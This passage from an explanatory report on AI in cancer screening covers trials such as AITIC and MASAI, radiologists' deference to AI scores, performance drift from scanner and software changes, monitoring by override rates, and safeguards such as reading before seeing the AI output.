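
A Spanish group tested that option prospectively. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the AITIC trial, in which 31,301 women in Córdoba had a routine screening examination between March 2022 and January 2024. The researchers compared two strategies on each woman's images. In the first, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the second, Transpara classed examinations with scores of 1 to 7 as normal without human review, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

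| | Double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without a human reader | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The AI strategy reduced human reading by 63.6% and found 15% more cancers. Its recall rate was also about 15% higher, which exceeded the trial's 5% limit, so it failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. A disproportionate number of the additional cancers were in situ. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, quotes the researchers as saying the results show the "feasibility" of partly automated screening, which seems a fair summary.

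The double readers saw every woman's images, so no one in the trial went without a human reader. This protected the women and showed which cancers the AI strategy would have missed. The double readers found 24 cancers that the AI strategy did not. Eleven were among the 19,917 examinations that had no human reader in the AI strategy. The other 13 were in examinations that scored high enough for two radiologists to read them with AI, but the cancers were still missed, either in those readings or in the recall decision that followed. The AI strategy also found 54 cancers that the double readers missed.

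The 11 cancers are rare evidence of what people can find in images a tool has cleared when they don't know it has cleared them. The double readers found 5.5 cancers per 10,000 low-risk examinations. In MASAI, which used the same version of the tool and the same cut-off, single readers who knew the score found 2.0 per 10,000.

That difference probably comes mostly from the type of imaging, not from deference. Nine of the 11 cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a series of slices, whereas MASAI used ordinary mammograms. The Spanish trial's workload figures imply that about 10,800 of its low-risk examinations were ordinary mammograms. The double readers found two cancers in those, or 1.9 per 10,000, which is practically the same rate as in MASAI. But two cancers in the Spanish trial and six in MASAI are too few to rule out an effect of deference.

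It does suggest that leaving examinations unread could lead to more missed cancers with tomosynthesis. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports a somewhat more reassuring retrospective estimate from a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations. The study estimated that using AI to choose which examinations people read could cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In Córdoba, the 11 cancers were 5.6% of those that double readers found.

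The paired design prevents the trial from comparing the two strategies on interval cancers, the outcome that matters most. Doctors followed up every woman recalled under either strategy, so nobody can observe what would have happened to a woman whose cancer the AI strategy had missed.

### Less specialised readers, and colonoscopy

The radiologists in MASAI were mostly experienced screening readers. In the United States, general radiologists read about 70% of screening mammograms. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports on a prospective study of 60 general radiologists and 35 breast specialists. With AI, the general radiologists' detection rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, about the same as the specialists' rate with AI. The general radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.06% to 10.4%, so each additional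 cancer came with about ten additional false alarms. The specialists did not improve significantly.

The gain came from the AI, the general radiologist and a breast specialist together. If a general radiologist cleared a mammogram that the AI flagged as suspicious, the system could send it to a specialist for another look. The general radiologists knew about this backup, which may have changed how readily they recalled women. It could also have made them less careful, as happened to the English pathologist who skipped a stain because the AI's output was coming. The study had no data on interval cancers, and its lead author works for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

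A large American colonoscopy trial randomised whole hospitals. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, compared 42 veterans' facilities that received the devices with 97 that did not. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports the results for more than 334,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without them.

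The control doctors worked at other facilities, so the devices could not have lowered their performance, as could happen in trials where the same doctors work with and without the tool. The gain of about five points also accounts for any decline in how doctors with the devices performed when they worked without them, because the rate for their facilities includes that work. The trial can't show how those doctors would do if the devices were removed. Calafiore cites a concern from an editorial that trainees could come to rely on the devices, which would hide a lack of skill until the devices were taken away.

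### What the trials leave untested

All of these trials measure how well people and a tool perform together while the tool is working. That is usually the right thing to measure for patients, and the results are mostly good. But anyone who relies on the radiologist as a safeguard also needs to know what the radiologist would do if the tool failed, which these trials don't measure.

If a software fault caused Transpara to give a score of 5 to a tenth of the cancers it would normally score 10, about 21 cancers in MASAI's interim data would move into a group of some 30,000 mammograms where radiologists expect to find almost nothing. Nobody would look at these mammograms under the Spanish strategy, while MASAI's rules would have one radiologist read each of them. That radiologist might well catch many of the cancers, which could be far more obvious than the subtle ones the tool normally scores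 low. But the radiologist would see the reassuring score first and might spend only a few seconds on the image.

When the tool works, screening misses similar numbers of cancers with or without a human reader for low-risk mammograms, so in a trial that reader seems to add little. The difference could be enormous if the tool were faulty. The human check is meant to protect against such faults, and a trial in which nothing goes wrong measures the time the check takes but not the protection it offers. This doesn't prove that the check is worth the time, and a radiologist who defers completely to the score provides no protection, however many mammograms they sign.

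The radiologists in these trials had also used the tools for only a short time. MASAI followed women for two years after screening, but its radiologists had used the tool for at most 20 months, and they worked without it in about half of their sessions. Eisemann and colleagues say that PRAIM's data come from a learning phase, and that radiologists' behaviour may change as they get used to the software. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that CT radiologists rejected far fewer of their tool's flags by the second year. It would be useful for any screening trial to collect similar data on how long radiologists spend on low-risk mammograms each year.

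England began a larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, as Zhang (2026) reports in Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. If the tool gives most women low scores, as it did in Sweden, researchers could test for deference by hiding the scores of half of those women, chosen at random, from radiologists.

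Even EDITH might be too small for that. If radiologists find two cancers per 10,000 low-risk mammograms without the score and one per 10,000 with it, researchers would need about 235,000 mammograms in each half for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need far fewer mammograms if they planted known cancers in the normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did.

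## Drift after deployment, and who would notice

A trial shows how a tool performed with the scanners, patients and software of the time. A hospital may keep using the tool for years while all three change. If the tool gets worse as a result, the radiologist or pathologist who sees its output every day is best placed to notice.

### Where drift comes from

Mammography tools usually work on processed images, which the X-ray machine has sharpened and adjusted for human eyes. Changing the machine's settings can therefore change the tool's scores even if the women and the tool stay the same. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected the settings of 498 British machines. They found seven models, each running between two and seven software versions. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%. The audit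 did not test how many of these differences affect an AI's scores, and some software updates probably don't change the image.

Patients change too, for instance when a programme starts inviting younger women. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) ran three AI systems on Swedish screening images. When they set the operating thresholds using only women in their forties and then applied them to women of all ages, the false positive rate rose by between 130% and 232%.

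If a disease becomes rarer, a flag is less likely to be right, even if the tool works as well as ever. The tool imagined earlier finds 90% of cancers and flags 5% of healthy women. When 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, about one in ten of its flags is right. If the rate halved to 3 in 1,000, only about one in twenty would be.

Developers can't avoid drift by training only on the latest images. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that developers can count a mammogram as normal only after a later screening confirms it, so their data are always a few years old.

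### Shifted thresholds and lost discrimination

Suppose a new scanner makes the tool score every mammogram ten points higher. The tool still ranks the women in the same order, so its AUC, which depends only on that order, stays the same. But at the old threshold the tool now flags far more women. The hospital can fix this by raising the threshold by ten points.

A loss of discrimination is harder to fix. If the tool gives cancers and healthy tissue more similar scores on the new images, the AUC falls. Moving the threshold can then reduce missed cancers only by adding false alarms, or the reverse. The manufacturer has to retrain the tool, or the hospital has to stop using it on those images.

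### Google's tool in London

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Google's mammography AI at two London screening services in the winter of 2023–24. The AI scored the mammograms of 9,266 women without affecting their care. The researchers had set its thresholds using data from 2016. After about two weeks, they checked how many women it would have recalled and reset the thresholds.

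| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the older data, so this looks like a shifted threshold rather than a loss of discrimination. But the evidence for that is weak, because the study had only 73 cancers, all detected by normal screening. A tool that had lost its ability to find cancers that people miss would have done just as well on this test. In the older data, which followed women for 39 months, the AI had flagged 25% of the interval cancers.

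Kelly and colleagues name several likely causes, including new scanners, a different mix of patients, and human readers who had become more selective. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer Hologic model, the Selenia Dimensions, and 6.3% of those whose mammograms came from its predecessor. These were different women, so the scanner may not explain the whole gap. But the predecessor produced about two-thirds of the older mammograms, so the thresholds came largely from a scanner that British clinics had more or less stopped using. It was not among the machines that Mackenzie and colleagues audited in 2023 and early 2024.

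### Loud drift and silent drift

The drift in London made the tool flag too many women. If the tool had been acting as a second reader, it would have sent many extra cases to arbitration, and staff would soon have complained. Drift that makes a tool miss more disease is hard to notice, because readers see fewer flags, or the usual number in the wrong places, and neither looks like a fault.

Mackenzie and colleagues describe another easily noticed change, in which an AI began flagging several times as many women for recall after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. The upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images in a way "hardly visible to the human eye", so readers could have noticed the extra flags but would have struggled to find the cause by looking at the images. A new threshold brought the recall rate down again. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that clinics cannot always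 reverse such upgrades.

A Swiss comparison shows what unnoticed drift could look like. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial tool on 22,673 mammograms from three scanner models. They first chose one threshold for all three models, then a separate one for each.

| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged, shared threshold | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
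| Cancers flagged, shared threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Women flagged, separate thresholds | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Cancers flagged, separate thresholds | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

The tool's licence covered all three models, and neither the screening programme nor its radiologists knew about the difference beforehand. A clinic that replaced a Siemens machine with a Philips one and kept the shared threshold would have welcomed the drop in flagged scans, while the tool missed about a third of the cancers.

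Blum and colleagues conclude that a separate threshold was not enough for the Philips machine, and that a programme might have to stop using the tool on it. That may be too pessimistic, because only 35 of the cancers came from Philips images and the threshold selected for that machine flagged fewer women than those for the other machines. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the missed cancers.

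A change of scanner can cause silent drift, in which the tool misses more cancers, or loud drift, in which it raises more false alarms, depending on which way the clinic switches. When Schurz and colleagues set thresholds on Philips images and applied them to GE images, the three systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. In the opposite direction, the systems found 11% to 33% more cancers, but false positives rose by 63% to 442%. The scanner brand alone doesn't predict which kind of drift will occur. On Philips images, the Swiss tool flagged too few cases with thresholds set largely on other makers' images, while the Swedish systems flagged too many with thresholds set on GE images.

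Manufacturers also change the tools themselves. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran two versions of Transpara, the tool used in MASAI, on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version was better overall, giving its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Among the 200 interval cancers, the number with a top score went from 90 to 89, but 23 cancers had gained the top score and 24 had lost it. So even an improved version can do worse on some cancers, and a radiologist who had learned where the old version tended to fail would have to learn the new version's weaknesses.

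### A warning system that failed both ways

An older example from outside imaging shows how differently staff respond to the two kinds of error. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by a hospital records software company, alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted its alerts as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% within about six weeks. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported the excess, and the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

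That is a fairly good result for human oversight. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the alerts may have been no less accurate than before, because the hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. A surge in alerts shows that something has changed, but someone still has to find out whether it was the tool or the patients.

Nobody on the wards had raised a similar concern about the patients the sepsis model missed. Sánchez describes an outside evaluation across 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before any independent evaluation. The poor results may not have been drift, since nobody had measured how well the model worked in those hospitals to begin with. According to Sánchez, clinicians can't judge a tool's performance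 across a population because they see its alerts one patient at a time. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that a second version does better, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 in four health systems. Its performance still varies a lot between institutions, and it produces many false alarms.

Staff may also stop responding to obvious errors. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that clinicians at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, partly because of their workload. If staff already ignore most of a tool's alerts, their behaviour will hardly change when the tool gets worse.

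### How long it takes to confirm a fall in sensitivity

Suppose a mammography tool's sensitivity falls from 85% to 75%. A programme that knows the old figure exactly wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using the usual 5% two-sided test. The number of cancers it needs is:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% test and the 80% chance. This gives:

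n = [(1.96 × 0.357 + 0.84 × 0.433) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 113 cancers

If 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, close to the detection rates Eisemann and colleagues report from Germany, the programme has to screen about 19,000 women. A clinic that screens 10,000 a year would need almost two years. It would then have to wait up to two more for the last interval cancers to appear, because leaving them out would hide many of the tool's misses. By then the tool would have missed about 23 more cancers than at its old sensitivity, although readers might have caught some of them.

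Assuming a known baseline understates the number of cancers needed. If the clinic also had to estimate the old sensitivity from a sample, it would need about 250 cancers from before the change and 250 from after it.

The same formula shows why people notice loud drift so much sooner. If a tool that normally flags 6% of women starts flagging 12%, a clinic can confirm the change after about 150 women, which may be a few days' work, without knowing who has cancer. A sharp drop in flags, like the one on the Swiss Philips images, would show up just as fast if someone were counting. So a hospital can catch some silent drift with little effort by tracking how many women the tool flags on each scanner. Kelly and colleagues found that recall rates varied a good deal from week to week, so small changes would take longer to confirm. Counting also won't reveal drift if the tool flags the usual number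 of women but picks the wrong ones.

Pooling results across a country speeds up part of this. Norway's programme screens about 250,000 women a year, according to Larsen and colleagues, so it would reach 19,000 women in four weeks, though it would still have to wait for the interval cancers. But pooling also makes local faults harder to detect. If sensitivity falls by ten percentage points on a tenth of the scanners, the national figure falls by only one point. Confirming a fall that small would take about 10,000 cancers, or nearly seven years of Norwegian screening.

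A programme therefore has to look at each scanner model and software version separately, which again leaves few cases in each group. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a fair test of one subgroup requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. They say this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the rate of cancers found in their own older data, it would take closer to 20,000 to 26,000.

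### Overrides as an early warning

When a tool gets worse, readers who form their own opinions will disagree with it more often, and they can start doing so the day the drift begins. A hospital that records overrides can see the increase long before the cancer registry is complete. This only works if readers are willing to disagree with the tool, as the German radiologists in PRAIM were when they rejected more than 1,000 of the AI's alerts.

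Hospitals already depend on comparing the AI's results with radiologists' reports, though not very systematically. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. The most common monitoring method was to make this comparison by hand, after the fact. Interviewees complained that they had no time set aside for it and that they struggled to get colleagues to record the AI's errors consistently. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's.

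This method treats the report as the truth, so it fails if the radiologist deferred to the AI's output when writing the report. The table assumes 1,000 cancers and a tool whose sensitivity falls from 85% to 75%. As before, m is the share of the tool's missed cancers that the reader also misses, and the reader accepts every correct flag. The last two columns show the sensitivity that the hospital would calculate if it counted only cancers found at screening.

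| m | Overrides that find a cancer, before | After | Tool's apparent sensitivity, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 105 | 175 | 89% | 81% |
| 60% | 60 | 100 | 93% | 88% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The values of m in the first two rows are close to those for the Nottingham readers without and with their tool. More deference makes the tool look better and its decline look smaller. If readers defer completely, the hospital calculates a perfect score both before and after the decline, and learns of the decline only when the missed cancers are found later.

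In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested an automated monitoring system at two NHS trusts. The system tracks the quality of chest X-rays, how often an AI reports each finding, and how often readers agree with it. The developers used old X-rays to simulate live use. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the AI's output in ten sessions over three months.

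Agreement stayed level at one trust but rose at the other, from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth according to the fitted model. The AI tools had not changed, so the readers or the particular cases they saw must have. Luis and colleagues say that, without knowing the correct diagnoses, they can't tell whether the readers had learned to trust a good tool or had begun to defer to it. The readers at the first trust were mostly experienced radiographers with time reserved for the task, while those at the second were trainee radiologists who fitted it in around their clinical duties. Four readers per site are too few to show whether experience or reserved time explains the different results, and only one of the four trainees showed a clear upward trend.

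Rising agreement is a problem for monitoring, whatever its cause. If readers accept slightly more of the tool's output each month while the tool gets slightly worse, the two trends can cancel out and leave the override rate flat. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found a falling rejection rate among CT radiologists, which on a dashboard would look like an improving tool.

The FAMOS trial also lost raw data from its second trust, because the platform deleted it after 30 days and the researchers tried to extract it too late. The trial therefore has no results from that trust on image quality or on how often the AI reported each finding. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform, and to their credit they report the loss as a lesson for future deployments.

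Hospitals can't monitor a tool by tracking how often radiologists override it if nobody reads the images. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* raises this problem for tools that would clear X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared X-rays.

### What regulators ask for after approval

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 warned that an AI device's performance "may change or degrade over time", as HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports. The draft said manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. Manufacturers must report serious injuries and malfunctions, but this requirement does little to reveal unnoticed drift, because someone first has to connect a missed cancer with the software.

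On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists human–AI interaction among the topics and says the request set no new expectations. The FDA also asked what should trigger a response when performance declines, according to 24x7's *FDA Seeks Public Comment on Real-World AI Medical Device Performance*. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) explains that most of the agency's earlier guidance on real-world evidence concerned one-off studies to support a regulatory decision, so the request was a change of emphasis.

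The framework for real-world evaluation was still to come in 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The law firm also lists final guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices among the FDA's priorities for the year. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to its device and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has drafted a *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) with separate sections on human oversight, monitoring in operation, and real-world performance.

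A change control plan suits updates like the new version of Transpara, and could also cover resetting a threshold for a new scanner. It helps less when the hospital makes the change. The AI's manufacturer may not know that an engineer has upgraded the X-ray machine, and the engineer may not know that the upgrade affects the AI. British physicists regularly test mammography machines but, according to Mackenzie and colleagues, do little routine testing of image processing, which caused the surge in recalls. Some large hospitals can monitor their AI themselves. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic has released 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice and recently stepped up its monitoring of them, but they found few other practical accounts to learn from.

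## Safeguards that have been tried, and what the law requires

Monitoring can show that a tool has got worse, but it doesn't help a radiologist spot a cancer the tool has missed. Designers, hospitals and teachers have other ideas for how to do that. Researchers have tested some in experiments, while others are supported mainly by recommendations.

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
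| Reading the case before seeing the AI's output | Experiments, mostly favourable, with one clear failure | Reading time |
| Alerts that appear only after a person calls the case normal | Used in a large screening study that did not compare alert designs | Time spent on false alerts |
| A lower threshold for marks | Calculations from real tools' results | More false marks |
| Explanations and confidence scores | Experiments, with several failures | More trust in wrong advice |
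| Planted test cases | Used in a hospital to measure missed cancers | Staff time |
| Regular sessions without AI | Recommended, with indirect evidence | Patients go without the tool's help |
| Feedback on overrides | Recommended; pathology reader studies have recorded overrides | Follow-up and staff time |
| Training about AI errors | Recommended; automation bias persisted after training in earlier experiments | Teaching time |

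### Reading first

A radiologist who has to record an opinion before seeing the AI's output can't be swayed by it while searching the image. Psychologists call this kind of design cognitive forcing because it makes people think before accepting an answer. Wu recommends the approach for trainees, who can then compare their own reasoning with the AI's. Pathology researchers have already tried it in reader studies, according to *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*.

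*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decision tasks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes research in which users who had to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong over-relied on the AI less than those who saw ordinary explanations. But users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, and a busy radiologist may look for ways around them.

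Three forcing designs clearly failed in a psychiatry study cited by *AI Watchdog*. In the study, 373 people judged patients' risk of violence, and none of the designs reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. The designs were particularly ineffective for people who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. The task may also have mattered, since people who have little idea how to predict violence have little basis for questioning the AI's answer.

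Even after a careful first reading, people can use the AI's output badly. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who reconsidered their own mammogram ratings after seeing an AI's ratings. When they changed a rating, they gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Sometimes the AI's output made them notice something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they may not have looked at the image again.

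A hospital must also decide what readers may change after seeing the AI output. Under the strictest rule, from the old CAD instructions, readers could use the marks only to add suspicious findings. That protects patients only if readers do the first reading as carefully as they would without AI, and the English pathologist who skipped a stain shows that they may not. The rule also rules out a possible benefit, since the Nottingham readers cleared more healthy women with their tool than without it.

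*Improving Clinical Imaging Systems using Cognition based Approaches* (2025) points out that independent reading reduces the time AI could save. In screening, the loss might be modest. If comparing the reader's opinion with the AI's took ten seconds per mammogram, a British reader with 5,000 mammograms a year would spend about 14 extra hours. A screening programme could still use the AI's score to decide how many people read each mammogram, as MASAI did, but hide the score until the reader had recorded a judgement. It would also have to hide whether there was a second reader, because a radiologist who knew they were reading alone could guess that the score was low.

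### Alerts after a normal reading, and AI as the first reader

In PRAIM, 204 cancers were diagnosed after safety-net alerts, which appeared only once a radiologist had called the mammogram normal. The study did not compare these with alerts that appear earlier, so it isn't clear how much the timing contributed. The safety net also can't catch a cancer that the tool misses too, and a reader who counts on getting an alert has less reason to search carefully.

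Another arrangement has the AI do the first reading and a person do the second. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that when the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was the AI rather than a human colleague. If second readers corrected 40% of a colleague's mistakes, for example, doubling the odds would mean correcting 57% of the AI's.

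This is evidence that people don't always defer more to a machine. But the second readers dismissed a few of the AI's correct flags, and final decisions were less accurate with the AI as first reader (80.8%, compared with 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms. Somebody also has to settle the extra disagreements. According to the same paper, arbitration rose 38% when AI replaced one radiologist in ScreenTrustCAD, and 11% in another evaluation, where people did 41% less reading overall.

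### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold leaves fewer missed cancers for readers to catch, which is why the Nottingham researchers recommend it. In the registry evaluation described earlier, the tool found 74.4% of cancers at its higher threshold and 94.0% at its lower one. Suppose readers miss 60% of the cancers that the tool misses. The share of all cancers that both miss is then:

- Higher threshold: 0.256 × 0.60 = 15.4%
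- Lower threshold: 0.060 × 0.60 = 3.6%

However, the lower threshold flags three times as many women, so readers have to dismiss many more flags, including some correct ones. If they dismissed no correct flags before and now dismiss one in eight, the whole gain disappears. That could easily happen, since readers in one of the British CAD experiments failed to recall 19% of the cancers that the software had correctly marked.

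### Explanations that made people trust wrong advice

Explanations can make people less likely to notice when an AI is wrong, although designers often hope that an explanation, such as a heatmap of the area behind the AI's score, will help. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. In one experiment, this happened even though the explanation had no basis in how the algorithm worked. In another, seeing how a model worked made people worse at detecting its errors.

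Explanations may still help when they make an answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task.

By that test, a heatmap on a mammogram is a poor safeguard. The radiologist still has to judge whether the highlighted tissue is cancer, and the heatmap may not draw attention to a cancer the AI missed. Explanations look more promising when the AI estimates the share of tumour cells. If it colours every cell it has counted as a tumour cell, a pathologist may quickly notice that it has included a cluster of inflammatory cells. Checking the coloured cells is much easier than counting hundreds of cells. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends tying explanations to evidence of this kind.

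General warnings can fail too. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even though the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

Unlike a warning, a confidence score can identify the cases that need a second look. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* favours calibrated probabilities; for example, about 20% of the cases scored at 20% should have the disease. But in the larynx experiment, pathologists accepted some of the AI's mistakes even though all of them were labelled low-confidence. The chest X-ray radiologists did worse when the AI gave an intermediate probability. A score can also lose its calibration when a hospital changes its scanner.

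### Planted cases

Evans and colleagues planted known cancers in radiologists' ordinary work to measure how many the radiologists missed. A hospital could do the same as a safeguard, using cancers that its own tool fails to mark. Its radiologists would then quickly learn how often they catch the tool's errors.

Planting 50 such cancers would measure a reader's catch rate to within about 14 percentage points. A British reader encounters about three a year naturally, so reaching 50 would take almost 17 years.

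Planted cases might also make readers search unmarked mammograms more carefully, because planting 50 a year would raise the share of those mammograms that show cancer from about one in 1,600 to about one in 90. But cancer may still be too rare for this to help much, since Evans's radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers when about 1% of cases had cancer.

Reading the cases would take under half an hour a year at 30 seconds per mammogram. Most of the effort would go into making the cases look real and removing them from the system before anyone wrote to the women whose images were used.

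### Sessions without AI

Regular sessions without AI could help readers keep their unaided skill. Wu argues that trainees may need deliberate opportunities to work without it, so that they struggle with difficult cases and find out why they were wrong. The chest CT radiologists' rebound after three months without AI is weak, indirect support for this.

Using real examinations for these sessions would put patients at risk. MASAI's radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, so a programme that ran one session in ten without AI would find about 14 fewer cancers per 100,000 women. Radiologists could avoid this by practising on old images, or by reading alone and checking the AI's output before they finish the report. This is harder for endoscopists, because if they ran CADe on the video of an unaided colonoscopy and it found a missed polyp, the patient would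 need another procedure.

### Feedback and training

*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* reports that some pathology reader studies have used software that records each case where the pathologist overrides the AI, so that a laboratory can review it. Wu suggests that AI could also analyse thousands of a trainee's cases to find patterns in their mistakes, which no single supervisor could do.

But override records are no better a measure of deference when used for feedback than when used for monitoring, so feedback would also have to cover cancers that both the reader and the tool missed. A hospital would have to wait for those cancers to be diagnosed between screenings, as interval cancers, or add test cases with known cancers that the tool misses.

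Training is easier to organise. Wu wants trainees to discuss cases in which the AI failed, and to learn which patients and images its developers used. This would probably help them understand a tool's weaknesses, but they may still defer to it too much. Green, citing Parasuraman and Manzey's review, reports that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system.

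### Pressure from lawsuits

Fear of a lawsuit could affect how radiologists use an AI tool, whatever the hospital's policy. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The table shows the share who held the radiologist liable, as reported by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI.

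| What the radiologist missed | AI had flagged it | AI had missed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

A radiologist who knows that rejecting a correct AI flag looks especially bad in court has a strong reason to accept the AI's flags. The radiologist has less legal reason to search for what the AI missed, because jurors are more forgiving when the AI missed it too. Legal pressure should therefore reduce the share of correct flags that readers dismiss, but do little to help them catch cancers the AI missed. It could also lead to more unnecessary tests.

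When jurors learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Hospitals that measure their tools' error rates to protect patients may therefore also protect their radiologists from liability.

In a later experiment, covered in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist using AI missed a brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had breached their duty of care if the radiologist reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% if the radiologist reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. This gives hospitals a legal reason to pay for a second review, and one of the two reviews could be done without AI. Both experiments used hypothetical cases, so real verdicts could differ, and neither measured whether radiologists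 change how they read scans.

### What hospitals do, and what clinicians fear

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). The group's president of academic delivery warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills.

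Tanner reports that Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, says "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is not there. Poon says part of his job is to work out which skills clinicians need to keep.

Many clinicians surveyed share this concern, but surveys of opinion can't show whether anyone has lost skill. Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 specialists in ten countries who perform lung and airway procedures.

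| Opinion | Share of specialists |
|---|---|
| Worried that routine AI use would erode procedural skill | 73% |
| Worried that trainees would get fewer chances to develop skill | 83% |
| Wanted training sessions without AI | 84% |
| Supported formal rules, such as a minimum number of procedures without AI | 70% |

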